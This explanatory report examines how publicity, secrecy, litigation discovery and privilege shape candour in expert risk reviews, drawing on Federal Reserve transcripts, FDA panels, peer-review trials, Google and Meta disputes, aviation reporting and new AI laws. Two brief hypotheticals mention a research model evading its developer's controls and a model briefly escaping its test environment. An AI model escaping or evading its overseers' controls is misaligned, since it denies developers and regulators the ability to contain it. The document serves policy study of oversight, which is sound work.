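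Committee members can also be less candid when they want to impress each other. Swank and Visser found that if one answer is much more likely in advance, these members may say what everyone expects instead of what they think. Reviewers at a company whose last ten models were safe enough to launch might hesitate to say that the eleventh is different, even in a closed meeting.

### Four ways to disclose a review

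A company can choose what to disclose and to whom. The table lists the models' predictions, not measurements, for four designs.

| Design | Pressure to conform | Incentive to prepare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named minutes, published promptly | High | High | The real discussion moves elsewhere |
| Anonymous votes | Medium | Low outside the room | A split still embarrasses the whole group |
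| Named record, published after a delay | Low if the outcome is known by then | High if reviewers expect to be judged later | The outcome may never be known |
| Reasons published without names | Low if nobody can guess the author | Medium, because readers can check the reasons | Details may identify the author |

Minutes that record who said what let outsiders judge each reviewer, but reviewers can avoid this by settling their differences beforehand. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predicted that a committee forced to publish transcripts will hold private pre-meetings. If a company's reviewers did this, the minutes would fully record the official meeting but miss most of the debate.

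When a company publishes a split vote without names, the dissenter's reputation suffers less but her colleagues' suffers more. After a two-to-one vote, readers rate all three reviewers at 44% if the names are withheld. If the names are public, readers rate the dissenter at 31% and the other two at 50%. Anonymity therefore gives her colleagues more reason to press her to agree.

Many governments already delay disclosure. Prat notes that more than 30 countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding, and that Swedish citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. For an AI developer, the release date would usually be too early to disclose a risk review, because the consequences of a release take longer to appear. A fixed date, such as a year after the review, would prevent managers from delaying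 disclosure until the outcome suits them.

Publishing reasons without names lets readers check the reasons without knowing who wrote them, an advantage that most of these models leave out. In the simplest models, a member only votes or states a conclusion, such as that the risk is "low", which readers can't check. A real reviewer can also give reasons, for example that the testers gave the model two hours for a task that takes experts two days.

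A developer could combine the last two designs by circulating the reasons without names and having internal audit keep the named record. After a year, an external reviewer could compare the named judgements with what happened.

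## Measured effects of secrecy and publicity on expert committees

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, publishes transcripts of its interest-rate debates after five years. A discovery in 1993 prompted this practice and let economists compare how the same officials talked before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words. Other researchers have studied laboratory committees, government drug panels and medical journals.

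### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom can vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that only the minutes survived, but staff typed up the discussions and kept copies before recording over the tapes (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). Most members learned this in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended the policy to new ones. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

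Economists call this a natural experiment because an event they did not control changed one condition and left the committee otherwise much the same. Members did not choose the change and few expected it, so the older transcripts show how they talked when they thought the public would never read them. But the change affected everyone at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that happened around 1993, such as a shift in the economy.

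### Disagreeing with the chair

At each meeting, members first described the state of the economy. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted. The votes were usually close to unanimous, so they are a poor guide to what members thought. Meade (2005) therefore used the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 to record whether members had disagreed with Greenspan out loud, and found much more disagreement in the discussion than in the votes. She pointed to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes but 9% in official decisions.

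*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used this measure to test whether publicity discouraged disagreement. After 1993, members were less likely to object to Greenspan's proposal in the discussion, even when the analysis allowed for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their votes, which had always been public, did not change. This is consistent with an effect of publicity, since only the discussion had gone from private to public.

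Meade and Stasavage also found that members became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour. This finding adds little, because such switches must become rarer if spoken objections fall and votes stay the same.

Greenspan's growing authority could also explain part of the result. A more dominant chair should have faced fewer dissenting votes as well as fewer spoken objections, but the number of dissenting votes did not change. Dissenting votes were already so rare, however, that a fall would have been hard to detect.

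### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues compared members with each other to separate the effect of publicity from that of changes in the economy. A change in the economy should affect all members, but publicity should affect newcomers more, because they have more to gain from impressing outsiders than members whose abilities are already well known. The researchers followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993 over the four years before and the four years after.

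The table covers the policy discussion, where members responded to Greenspan's proposal. The last column gives the extra change for a newcomer, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of Fed experience. Percentages are relative to the average before the change.

| Measure | Average change, all members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
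| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members said more in fewer turns, so their average statement grew by about half. They asked fewer questions and read out more figures. Editing may account for some of the drop in short remarks, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993. But editing can't easily explain why newcomers changed more than veterans. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no such differences.

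The evidence on disagreement is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used software to sort the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, then used Meade's records to work out which topics went with dissent, rather than reading each speech for objections. The 3.5% in the table is a rise of about three percentage points in a predicted probability. When they ran the same comparison with the hand-coded records of disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. It is therefore fairly certain that publicity made the debate stiffer, and likely that it made members hide disagreements.

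The case for publicity comes mainly from the earlier part of the meeting, when members described the economy after weeks of gathering information. Newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% more than veterans', and the share of time they spent on data rose by 24% more. They also raised topics that their colleagues did not. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as better preparation. Some of the change could come from members quoting figures to look diligent to future readers, but that explains the wider range of topics less well.

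The researchers then asked whether newcomers' remarks had become more useful to their colleagues. They measured a member's influence by how much others took up that member's topics, such as inflation, at the next meeting, and gave more weight to influence on influential people. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose relative to veterans' by about 2% to 12%, depending on the method. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

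Conformity could produce some of that result. A newcomer who sticks to the topics everyone is discussing will seem to predict the next meeting if those topics come up again. But newcomers' influence also rose when measured within a single meeting, from the economic discussion to the policy discussion, and their topics in the economic discussion had become less like everyone else's. The preparation effect therefore looks real, though neither it nor the influence measure shows that the Fed set better interest rates.

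The Fed's experience also casts some doubt on the idea that publishing named opinions after a delay discourages conformity. The Fed releases its transcripts after five years, when readers know what happened to inflation and jobs, yet publicity still seems to have made newcomers more cautious. This may be because outsiders can rarely tell, even with hindsight, whether a quarter-point change in interest rates was right. They could find it just as hard to judge an AI developer's decision to release a model.

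In 2015 the Bank of England promised to publish transcripts of the second day of its rate-setting meetings, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Members have tended to debate freely on the first day and read out prepared statements of their positions on the second. Hansen and colleagues think this compromise gets most of the benefit of publicity with little harm, because members have done their thinking before they read out their statements. An AI developer could similarly publish reviewers' written assessments but keep their first, unrehearsed discussion private.

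### Committees in a laboratory

Nobody knows what the right interest rate was at each of the Fed's meetings, so the transcripts can't show whether publicity led to more mistakes. Fehrler and Hughes tested their model of committees in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer. Members received private information of varying accuracy, discussed it and voted. Outsiders saw only the committee's decision under one rule, the decision and each member's vote under a second, and the discussion as well under a third.

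Fehrler and Hughes reported that publicity made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in the discussion and in the vote. An earlier version of the paper also reported a strong effect on error rates. This effect largely matched the model, which predicts that public committees make fewer wrong changes but miss more right ones.

Members withheld less information in discussion than the model predicted. Some people apparently share what they know even when it makes them look less able. The model's estimates of how much publicity discourages members from speaking are therefore probably too high for people like these participants, but they may be too low for employees, who have a career at stake and not just a good rating in an experiment.

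The laboratory committees met briefly and had a clear question with a known answer. The experiment is good evidence that concern for reputation can spoil a discussion, because the researchers created that concern and controlled who saw what. It does not reliably show how large the effect would be among colleagues who have worked together for years and expect to continue.

### Drug panels and the order of votes

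The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs and medical devices. Panel members used to announce their votes one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. In 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, but the votes remained public, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) explain in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*.

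*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how often panel members had copied earlier voters. By its estimate, about half were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes went the other way. But many members already agreed with the earlier voters, so they copied them in only about 9% of the sequential votes.

On a panel of twelve, 9% is about one vote. If one member privately opposed a drug but followed the others, a recorded vote of seven to five in favour would conceal an even split. The researchers could not observe private opinions, so they inferred the copying from voting patterns with a statistical model, and their estimate depends on that model's assumptions.

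These findings concern the order of votes, not secrecy. The FDA stopped members from hearing each other's votes before casting their own, but it hid nothing from the public. An AI developer could close its meeting to all outsiders and still have reviewers give their opinions one at a time, which would put the last reviewer under the same pressure to copy as a member of the old FDA panels. A company that wants less copying can collect votes simultaneously without making anything more confidential.

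Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of the discussion before it. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines split votes on the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005 and reports that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once.

Simple copying would produce the opposite result, because a late speaker who copied would join the majority. Late speakers may have had more time to find faults in the earlier arguments, or the panel may have tended to seat certain kinds of expert at the end. The analysis covered only one panel and left out unanimous votes, where copying may have been most complete. The result suggests that speaking order can matter in more than one way, but it doesn't refute Newham and Midjord's estimate.

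Speaking order probably affected the Fed's results too. Greenspan proposed an interest rate before the others gave their views on policy, so anyone who objected was disagreeing with the chair. Publicity might have discouraged disagreement less if he had spoken last. A chief executive who attends a risk review could easily wait to speak until everyone else has given an opinion.

### Naming the reviewers of medical papers

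Medical journals usually hide the names of expert reviewers from a paper's authors, but some have run randomised trials of naming them. In 1999, van Rooyen and colleagues took 125 papers submitted to the *British Medical Journal* and randomly chose which reviewers to identify to the authors. They analysed 226 reports and found no significant difference in quality. The journal began to open up its reviewing that year because of this result, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*.

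Walsh and colleagues (2000) ran a similar trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Signed reports scored 5.5% higher for quality, and did especially well on discussion of methods and constructiveness. But 77 of the 322 reviewers (24%) declined to sign. If they expected to write the harshest reviews, or had the most to fear from an angry author, the benefits of naming reviewers could look greater in a trial than they would be in ordinary use.

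*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of these and other trials. Naming reviewers, either to the authors or to a fellow reviewer, raised the quality of their reports by 0.14 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average report from a named reviewer would be better than about 56% of anonymous ones. The three trials that measured time spent reviewing found no clear difference overall.

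Naming reviewers had a larger effect on their recommendations, cutting the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection by 44%. For example, if half of anonymous reviewers recommended rejection, about 36% of named ones would. With three reviewers working independently, the chance that at least one recommended rejection would fall from about 88% to 74%. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 6% to 67%), and results varied considerably between trials.

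Named reviewers might have been less candid, writing "revise" when they privately thought "reject". They might also have been fairer, because they would have to stand behind what they wrote. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations, since nobody recorded what the reviewers privately believed. The quality scores don't help much, because they measure whether a report is thorough and constructive, and a report can be both while stopping short of the reviewer's real conclusion. Bruce and colleagues note that none of the trials tested whether a recommendation to reject was related to the quality of the published study.

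Later evidence on quality is similar but mostly comes from comparisons without random assignment. The review *The academic impact of Open Science* describes an analysis of journals that let reviewers choose whether to sign their reports. Signed reports were 15% longer on average, but reviewers who choose to sign may have more to say. Even the randomised trials may not represent ordinary reviewing, because participants often know they are in an experiment, as *The present and future of peer review* points out.

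### What each study changed

| Setting | Who could newly see what | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | The public, each member's remarks, after five years | Spoken disagreement with the chair | Less common |
| Federal Reserve | As above | Questions in the policy discussion | 29% fewer |
| Federal Reserve, newcomers against veterans | As above | Numbers quoted when describing the economy | 48% more |
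| Laboratory committees | Outsiders, the votes or also the discussion | Combining members' information | Worse, with a strong effect on errors |
| FDA panels | Nobody. Members stopped hearing earlier votes before casting their own | Copied votes under the old system | About 9% |
| Medical journals, pooled trials | Authors or fellow reviewers, the reviewer's name | Quality of reports | 0.14 standard deviations higher |
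| Medical journals, pooled trials | As above | Recommendations to reject | Odds 44% lower |

Publicity seems to improve prepared work slightly and to make people more guarded when they have to disagree with someone. The Fed studies and the journal trials both suggest this, although their participants and measures were very different.

### Reviewing an employer's own product

The Fed studies examine the effects of hiding a debate from the public. Greenspan heard every objection before and after 1993, so the studies can't show what members would have said if he had not known who was speaking. Some evidence suggests that the presence of Greenspan or other senior officials mattered. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said in a 1987 book that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed tended to moderate his opposition to the Fed's governors. At that time,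 members still thought their debates would remain private.

An employee of an AI developer has less protection than Roos did. Regional Fed presidents serve five-year terms and governors serve terms of up to 14 years, whereas most companies can dismiss a researcher at short notice. Fear of the public may therefore account for less of the pressure on researchers than it did at the Fed. If so, keeping a risk review from the public would make it only a little more candid.

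The effect on newcomers probably transfers better. Junior safety researchers are still building their reputations, and many may hope to work later for another developer, a university or a government. If the company published their names beside their opinions, they would have reason to prepare carefully but also to avoid standing out. A developer that compared only the average opinion before and after it began publishing names might miss this, just as the average change at the Fed did not show the full effect on newcomers.

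The journal trials resemble a different part of a company's review, in which a product team wants its model released much as authors want their paper published. Both may resent a reviewer who objects. The trials suggest that reviewers are gentler when the people they are judging know their names. The effect could well be stronger inside a company, where a reviewer may have lunch with the team and need its help next month. Hiding reviewers' names from the product team therefore has some experimental support, although it slightly lowers the quality of the reviews.

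But the journals' editors, who decided what to publish, normally knew who had written each report. The trials therefore tested the effect of hiding reviewers' identities from the people under review, not from the decision-maker. The laboratory experiment comes closer to testing secrecy from a decision-maker, because its rules withheld information from the people whom members wanted to impress. However, those people could not promote or dismiss anyone, and the members had no product of their own to protect.

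The 9% estimate from FDA panels shows that experts copy each other when they hear earlier votes. This doesn't depend on who pays them, so the finding also applies to employees reviewing risks at an AI developer. If anything, employees have more reason to copy, since their managers may speak before them. The estimate provides little evidence about loyalty to an employer, because FDA panel members are outsiders.

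A developer could test the missing case directly by asking 60 reviewers for the probability that a model will cause a given kind of harm, after randomly telling half of them that the chief executive will see their names and half that only internal audit will. If individual estimates typically varied by 20 percentage points, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more between the groups. Asking every reviewer about two models, one under each rule and in random order, would be more sensitive. If half of the variation came from stable differences between cautious and relaxed reviewers, this second design could detect a difference of about seven points. It would still be likely to miss a four-point difference, such as reviewers writing 4% when they believed 8%, so the company would need to repeat the test over several releases.

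## How law affects what is written down and who reads it

Even if a developer promises its reviewers that only internal audit will see their names, a lawsuit could force it to disclose them to a court. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. These can include emails, chat messages, drafts and test results. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it also has to stop deleting material that might matter to the case.

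The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication", because companies need lawyers to tell them how to obey the law. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a filter failed 30 of 100 tests, the conversation may stay private, but the company may still have to hand over the test results.

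### What a reviewer does with an awkward number

If the reviewer who puts the risk from a new model at 8% emails that figure to colleagues and an attack follows, a lawyer for the victims may read the email to a jury as proof that the company knew of the risk. She can avoid this by writing "low" or by raising the matter only in conversation. She can also send her memo to a company lawyer and ask for legal advice, which may let her keep the figure in.

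The last choice limits who can read the memo, though it seems the best one for candour. Showing a privileged document to outsiders usually ends the privilege. The federal appeals court covering California has held that this applies even when the outsider is a government investigator. A developer that gave a privileged risk memo to an external reviewer or a regulator might therefore also have to give it to people suing the company.

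Discovery can also encourage people to write things down, since a company accused of carelessness will want to show that it considered the danger. But a company can't rely on its lawyers' advice in court and also keep that advice secret. OpenAI has faced this choice in a copyright case. An employee downloaded pirated books in 2018, and OpenAI trained two of its models on them. OpenAI deleted the two datasets of these books in 2022 and later told the authors suing it that it did so because the datasets were no longer in use. When the authors asked for all the reasons, OpenAI claimed privilege.

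A magistrate judge ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived its attorney-client privilege. Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reversed that ruling, partly because OpenAI had promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was lawful. A developer sued over a dangerous release might have to give up a similar argument to keep its legal advice confidential. It could not tell jurors that its lawyers had thought the release responsible without showing them the advice.

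### Google's chats

From 2008, Google deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless somebody switched on the history setting. According to the ABA Journal, it kept doing so after receiving notice to preserve evidence for a government antitrust case about its search engine. In a separate case over its app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had given each employee "carte blanche" to decide which chats to keep, according to Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. Google replied that its teams had worked conscientiously for years to answer discovery requests.

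Google later switched chat history on by default. When the opposing lawyer suggested it did this because it "got caught", Google's chief lawyer, Kent Walker, said employees had not been following the company's directions, according to The Verge's *Judge James Donato rejects Google's assertion that chats should have been treated* (2023).

Google also ran a training called "Communicate With Care", which taught employees to add a lawyer to certain messages. The Justice Department's 2020 complaint in the search case alleged that Google told employees to avoid words such as "crush" and "block" when writing about competitors. Such advice can be sensible, because a salesperson who boasts about crushing a rival may mean only that his product is better. Routing messages through lawyers is harder to defend when nobody wants legal advice. Edelman reports in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*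 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged just to show that they were confidential.

Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the search case in August 2024, wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions, because the missing chats would not have changed his finding that Google had broken the law. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found a "systemic disregard" of the rules on evidence and misuse of privilege in a case about advertising technology, but declined to impose a sanction at that stage, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025). Only Donato imposed a consequence, by allowing jurors to assume the lost chats would have hurt Google.

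These findings establish that Google failed to keep evidence, but not how frank the lost messages were. In a filing quoted in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (Edelman, 2025), the plaintiffs in the advertising case claimed that chat was one of the only places where employees felt free to write candid opinions. The plaintiffs had an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that people who must be careful in email will be franker in a chat that disappears the next day.

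If an AI developer deleted messages this way, both its opponents and its own directors would lose information. An internal auditor checking whether a risk summary matched what the testers believed would look for the messages the company had deleted.

### Meta's research on young users

The dispute about Meta concerns what lawyers told researchers to study and write. In September 2025 two former researchers testified to a US Senate subcommittee, and four other current and former employees supported their disclosures. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) alleges that after a colleague leaked documents in 2021, Meta assigned researchers on sensitive subjects a legal partner who had to approve their plans, data and reports. It also alleges that Meta softened findings and destroyed recordings and notes.

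Sattizahn said he had found that virtual reality caused psychological harm to some users, especially women, and that Meta then removed questions about such harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know. In Germany, his team heard that underage users had received demands for sex acts, and he said Meta told him to erase the evidence.

Internal Meta documents also advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal", according to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). A Meta spokeswoman called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" based on cherry-picked examples, and said the company stood by its research team's work.

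A court ruling followed in October but concerned different material. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the District was suing Meta over harm to teenagers and wanted four documents, dated from November 2022 to July 2023, in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private. Two contained advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation to executives on harmful content.

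Privilege doesn't cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime, a fraud or, in the District, some other kinds of serious misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability, and she ordered it to hand over the documents. Probable cause is a low standard, and she said she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact acted on the advice. Meta told Bloomberg Law that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025).

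Two California courts then reviewed the same four documents and upheld the privilege. In the federal case, the judge accepted that earlier versions of the studies and slides still existed and ordered Meta to produce them. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that, because the plaintiffs could compare the versions and see every change, the judge found that no evidence had gone missing. The judge also warned that his ruling would lose its basis if the earlier versions did not exist.

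Meta's appeal in the District left the disagreement unresolved. The appeals court refused in July 2026 to overturn Williams's orders, but said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta in that appeal, makes the best case for the lawyers. Almost any advice on avoiding lawsuits could make it harder for someone to win a suit against the company, so Williams's reasoning might remove privilege from ordinary legal work. For instance, lawyers routinely point out that a draft presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. If companies can't predict whether such advice will stay private, they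 may stop asking for it.

This argument is strong for lawyers' advice on wording but weaker for their advice on what to study. The second California court held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. A company can therefore follow private legal advice not to study a dangerous question, and a court will have no earlier version to compare.

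Even if earlier versions of a document survive, they may come to light too late to help people inside the company. The slides for Meta's executives changed over time. Plaintiffs may see the original years later, but an executive at the presentation could have seen only the later version. At an AI developer, a lawyer could similarly replace "8%" with "low" before the chief executive decides on a launch. The simplest protection is for lawyers to comment on a risk report in a separate note and leave its wording alone.

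A developer can't make its whole safety process privileged by inviting a lawyer. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge distinguished legal advice from business advice and refused to let Meta broadly block a former researcher from testifying about his dealings with in-house lawyers. A lawyer who tells a review committee that a filter seems good enough for launch is probably giving business advice.

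### Pilots and NASA

Other industries have tried to get more candid reports by protecting the people who write them. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

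The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA's analysts remove the names before they share anything, and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter.

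The FAA has added limited immunity for pilots who report their mistakes to NASA within ten days. If a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude and reports it in time, and the FAA later learns of the error from radar, it can still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. It also doesn't cover a pilot with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

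The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives more than 8,000. Electronic forms and airlines' own reporting programmes account for some of the growth. Denmark offers a clearer comparison. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers to report incidents, made failing to report an offence, and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. Its air navigation service, Naviair, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

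It is much harder to tell how many lives this has saved. NASA's reports have led to warnings about confusing charts, runway layouts and equipment, and flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and radar have also improved. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. The Danish figures are good evidence that fear of punishment had kept controllers quiet, but they provide little evidence about accidents.

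### Hospitals and the objection from patients

American hospitals face lawsuits as well as regulators, so Congress made their reviews of mistakes legally privileged. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to an outside patient safety organisation, and in most cases nobody can obtain that analysis for a lawsuit. The hospital can't hide the original medical records this way. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart, but usually not the colleagues' discussion of why it happened.

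The US health department's inspector general studied patients who left hospital in October 2008, a few months before the Act's main rules took effect, and found that incident-reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed them. Staff often had not recognised the harm as something to report, a problem that legal protection can't fix.

In 2019 the inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals treating Medicare patients worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those hospitals said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent later events. The 80% figure reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than measured reductions in harm, and hospitals that pay for a service may overestimate its value.

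Patients and their lawyers object that privilege lets hospitals hide negligence. In 2004 Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to records of harmful medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use the federal Act to withhold reports that Florida law required them to keep. The objection is strongest when the privileged analysis contains the only clear account of what went wrong. Congress tried to address it by protecting the analysis but not the facts, which works only if someone has recorded the facts separately.

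A similar rule for AI developers might protect a reviewer's opinion that the risk is 8%, but not the test logs, the model's outputs or the decision to launch. It should also exclude deliberate violations, as the aviation immunity does. Without these limits, a company could keep any evidence it wanted out of court by putting it through its review process.

### New duties to report

Recent laws on AI mostly require reports without offering this kind of protection. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This includes models that no customer has used, such as a research model that might evade its developer's controls. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable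 schedule.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. But the Act doesn't make them privileged, and someone suing a developer could still ask the company for its copy. Staff who draft a summary therefore have to think about a future jury as well as the official who will receive it.

The European Union's AI Act sets the legal duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a confidential report on each covered model, usually by the time they release it. They must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Having to state those conditions helps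 candour because it makes a vague assurance hard to defend.

The code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs of such a culture it suggests are that staff can challenge decisions, say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and use the reporting channels.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 and California's 2026 auditing laws also open developers' reviews to officials or auditors. The table lists the main duties in California, the EU and New York, and the voluntary White House accord.

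| Measure | What a developer provides | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | Public | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| | Summaries of internal-use risk, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework, model reports and serious-incident reports | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
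| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Public, and a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal monitoring team, external auditor and board committee | The company itself | None | Team and auditor due by the end of 2026, committee by 31 January 2027 |

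A company could ignore the accord without breaking the law, but the accord could still change what reviewers write. An auditor who compares the final report with the raw results may notice things that a regulator reading a summary would miss.

### Frankness with a regulator who can punish

Banks with less capital reported less risk to the regulators who set their capital requirements, and pilots wouldn't confess freely to the FAA. Both cases suggest that a confidential report to a regulator who can punish will be guarded. How guarded it is probably depends on which admissions lead to a penalty.

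A developer can violate SB 53 by ignoring its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not merely by having a dangerous model. Summaries are therefore likely to be fairly frank about what a model can do and much more guarded about whether staff skipped a required test. Developers also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since it is hard to show that they violated a vague commitment.

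In Europe, the AI Office can order a provider to reduce a model's risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that admits a high risk could therefore lose its European market even if it followed every procedure. This gives its staff more reason to understate the danger itself, although the AI Office can also fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests.

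Penalties for false statements deter outright lies more than they deter vagueness. If the reviewer's figure of 8% becomes "low" in the summary, an official who has never seen the figure can't easily prove that the summary is misleading. SB 53 also excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. That is fair to an honest reviewer who turns out to be wrong, but a company that has kept no record of her figure can also use the exception.

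The size of the penalty matters less than one might expect. SB 53's duties for large developers apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 18 hours' revenue. Delaying a major model for a month would cost far more. A fine of 3% of turnover is much more serious, since a company with turnover of €20 billion would owe €600 million. But if the same regulator can fine a company both for a breach and for hiding it, a larger fine may make the company more careful about what it admits.

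Denmark's rule avoids this by penalizing people for failing to report a mistake, but not for a mistake they report. AI regulators could treat near misses the same way. Suppose a tester finds that a model briefly escaped its test environment because she set the controls wrongly. She could report this to a body with no power to fine her or her employer, and would face a penalty only if she concealed it. The developer would still be liable for actual harm, and auditors could still inspect its logs.

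California's current arrangement does less to encourage candor. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, and in November 2026 the same office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers at every large developer therefore have good reason to read the next summary closely before it goes to the state.

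## What second reviewers of confidential risk reports found

People who read only the public version of a risk report can't tell whether the writers left out their most serious concerns. A reviewer with the confidential version can check what the company cut from the public one, and a reviewer who can also question the staff may learn whether the confidential version matches what they believe. This combination is the closest available test of candour. Most of the published examples concern Anthropic, which has shown METR confidential material for several reviews since August 2025.

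### Who sees the full text

Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share the unredacted report with all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic then narrowed this to at least 200 employees, explaining that some facts may be relevant to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grows.

The number of readers matters because Anthropic relies on them to object if the public version leaves out too much. Suppose the company had 4,000 staff, and three of them knew a redacted passage was wrong. If Anthropic picked the 200 readers at random, the chance that at least one of the three would see the passage would be about 14%. In practice it would probably pick people who know the subject, which would raise the chance, but some of them would also have helped write the report.

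Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each cut in the public version. An external reviewer then comments on the cuts without revealing what was cut. The reviewer considers whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the cuts balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the cut text affects the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

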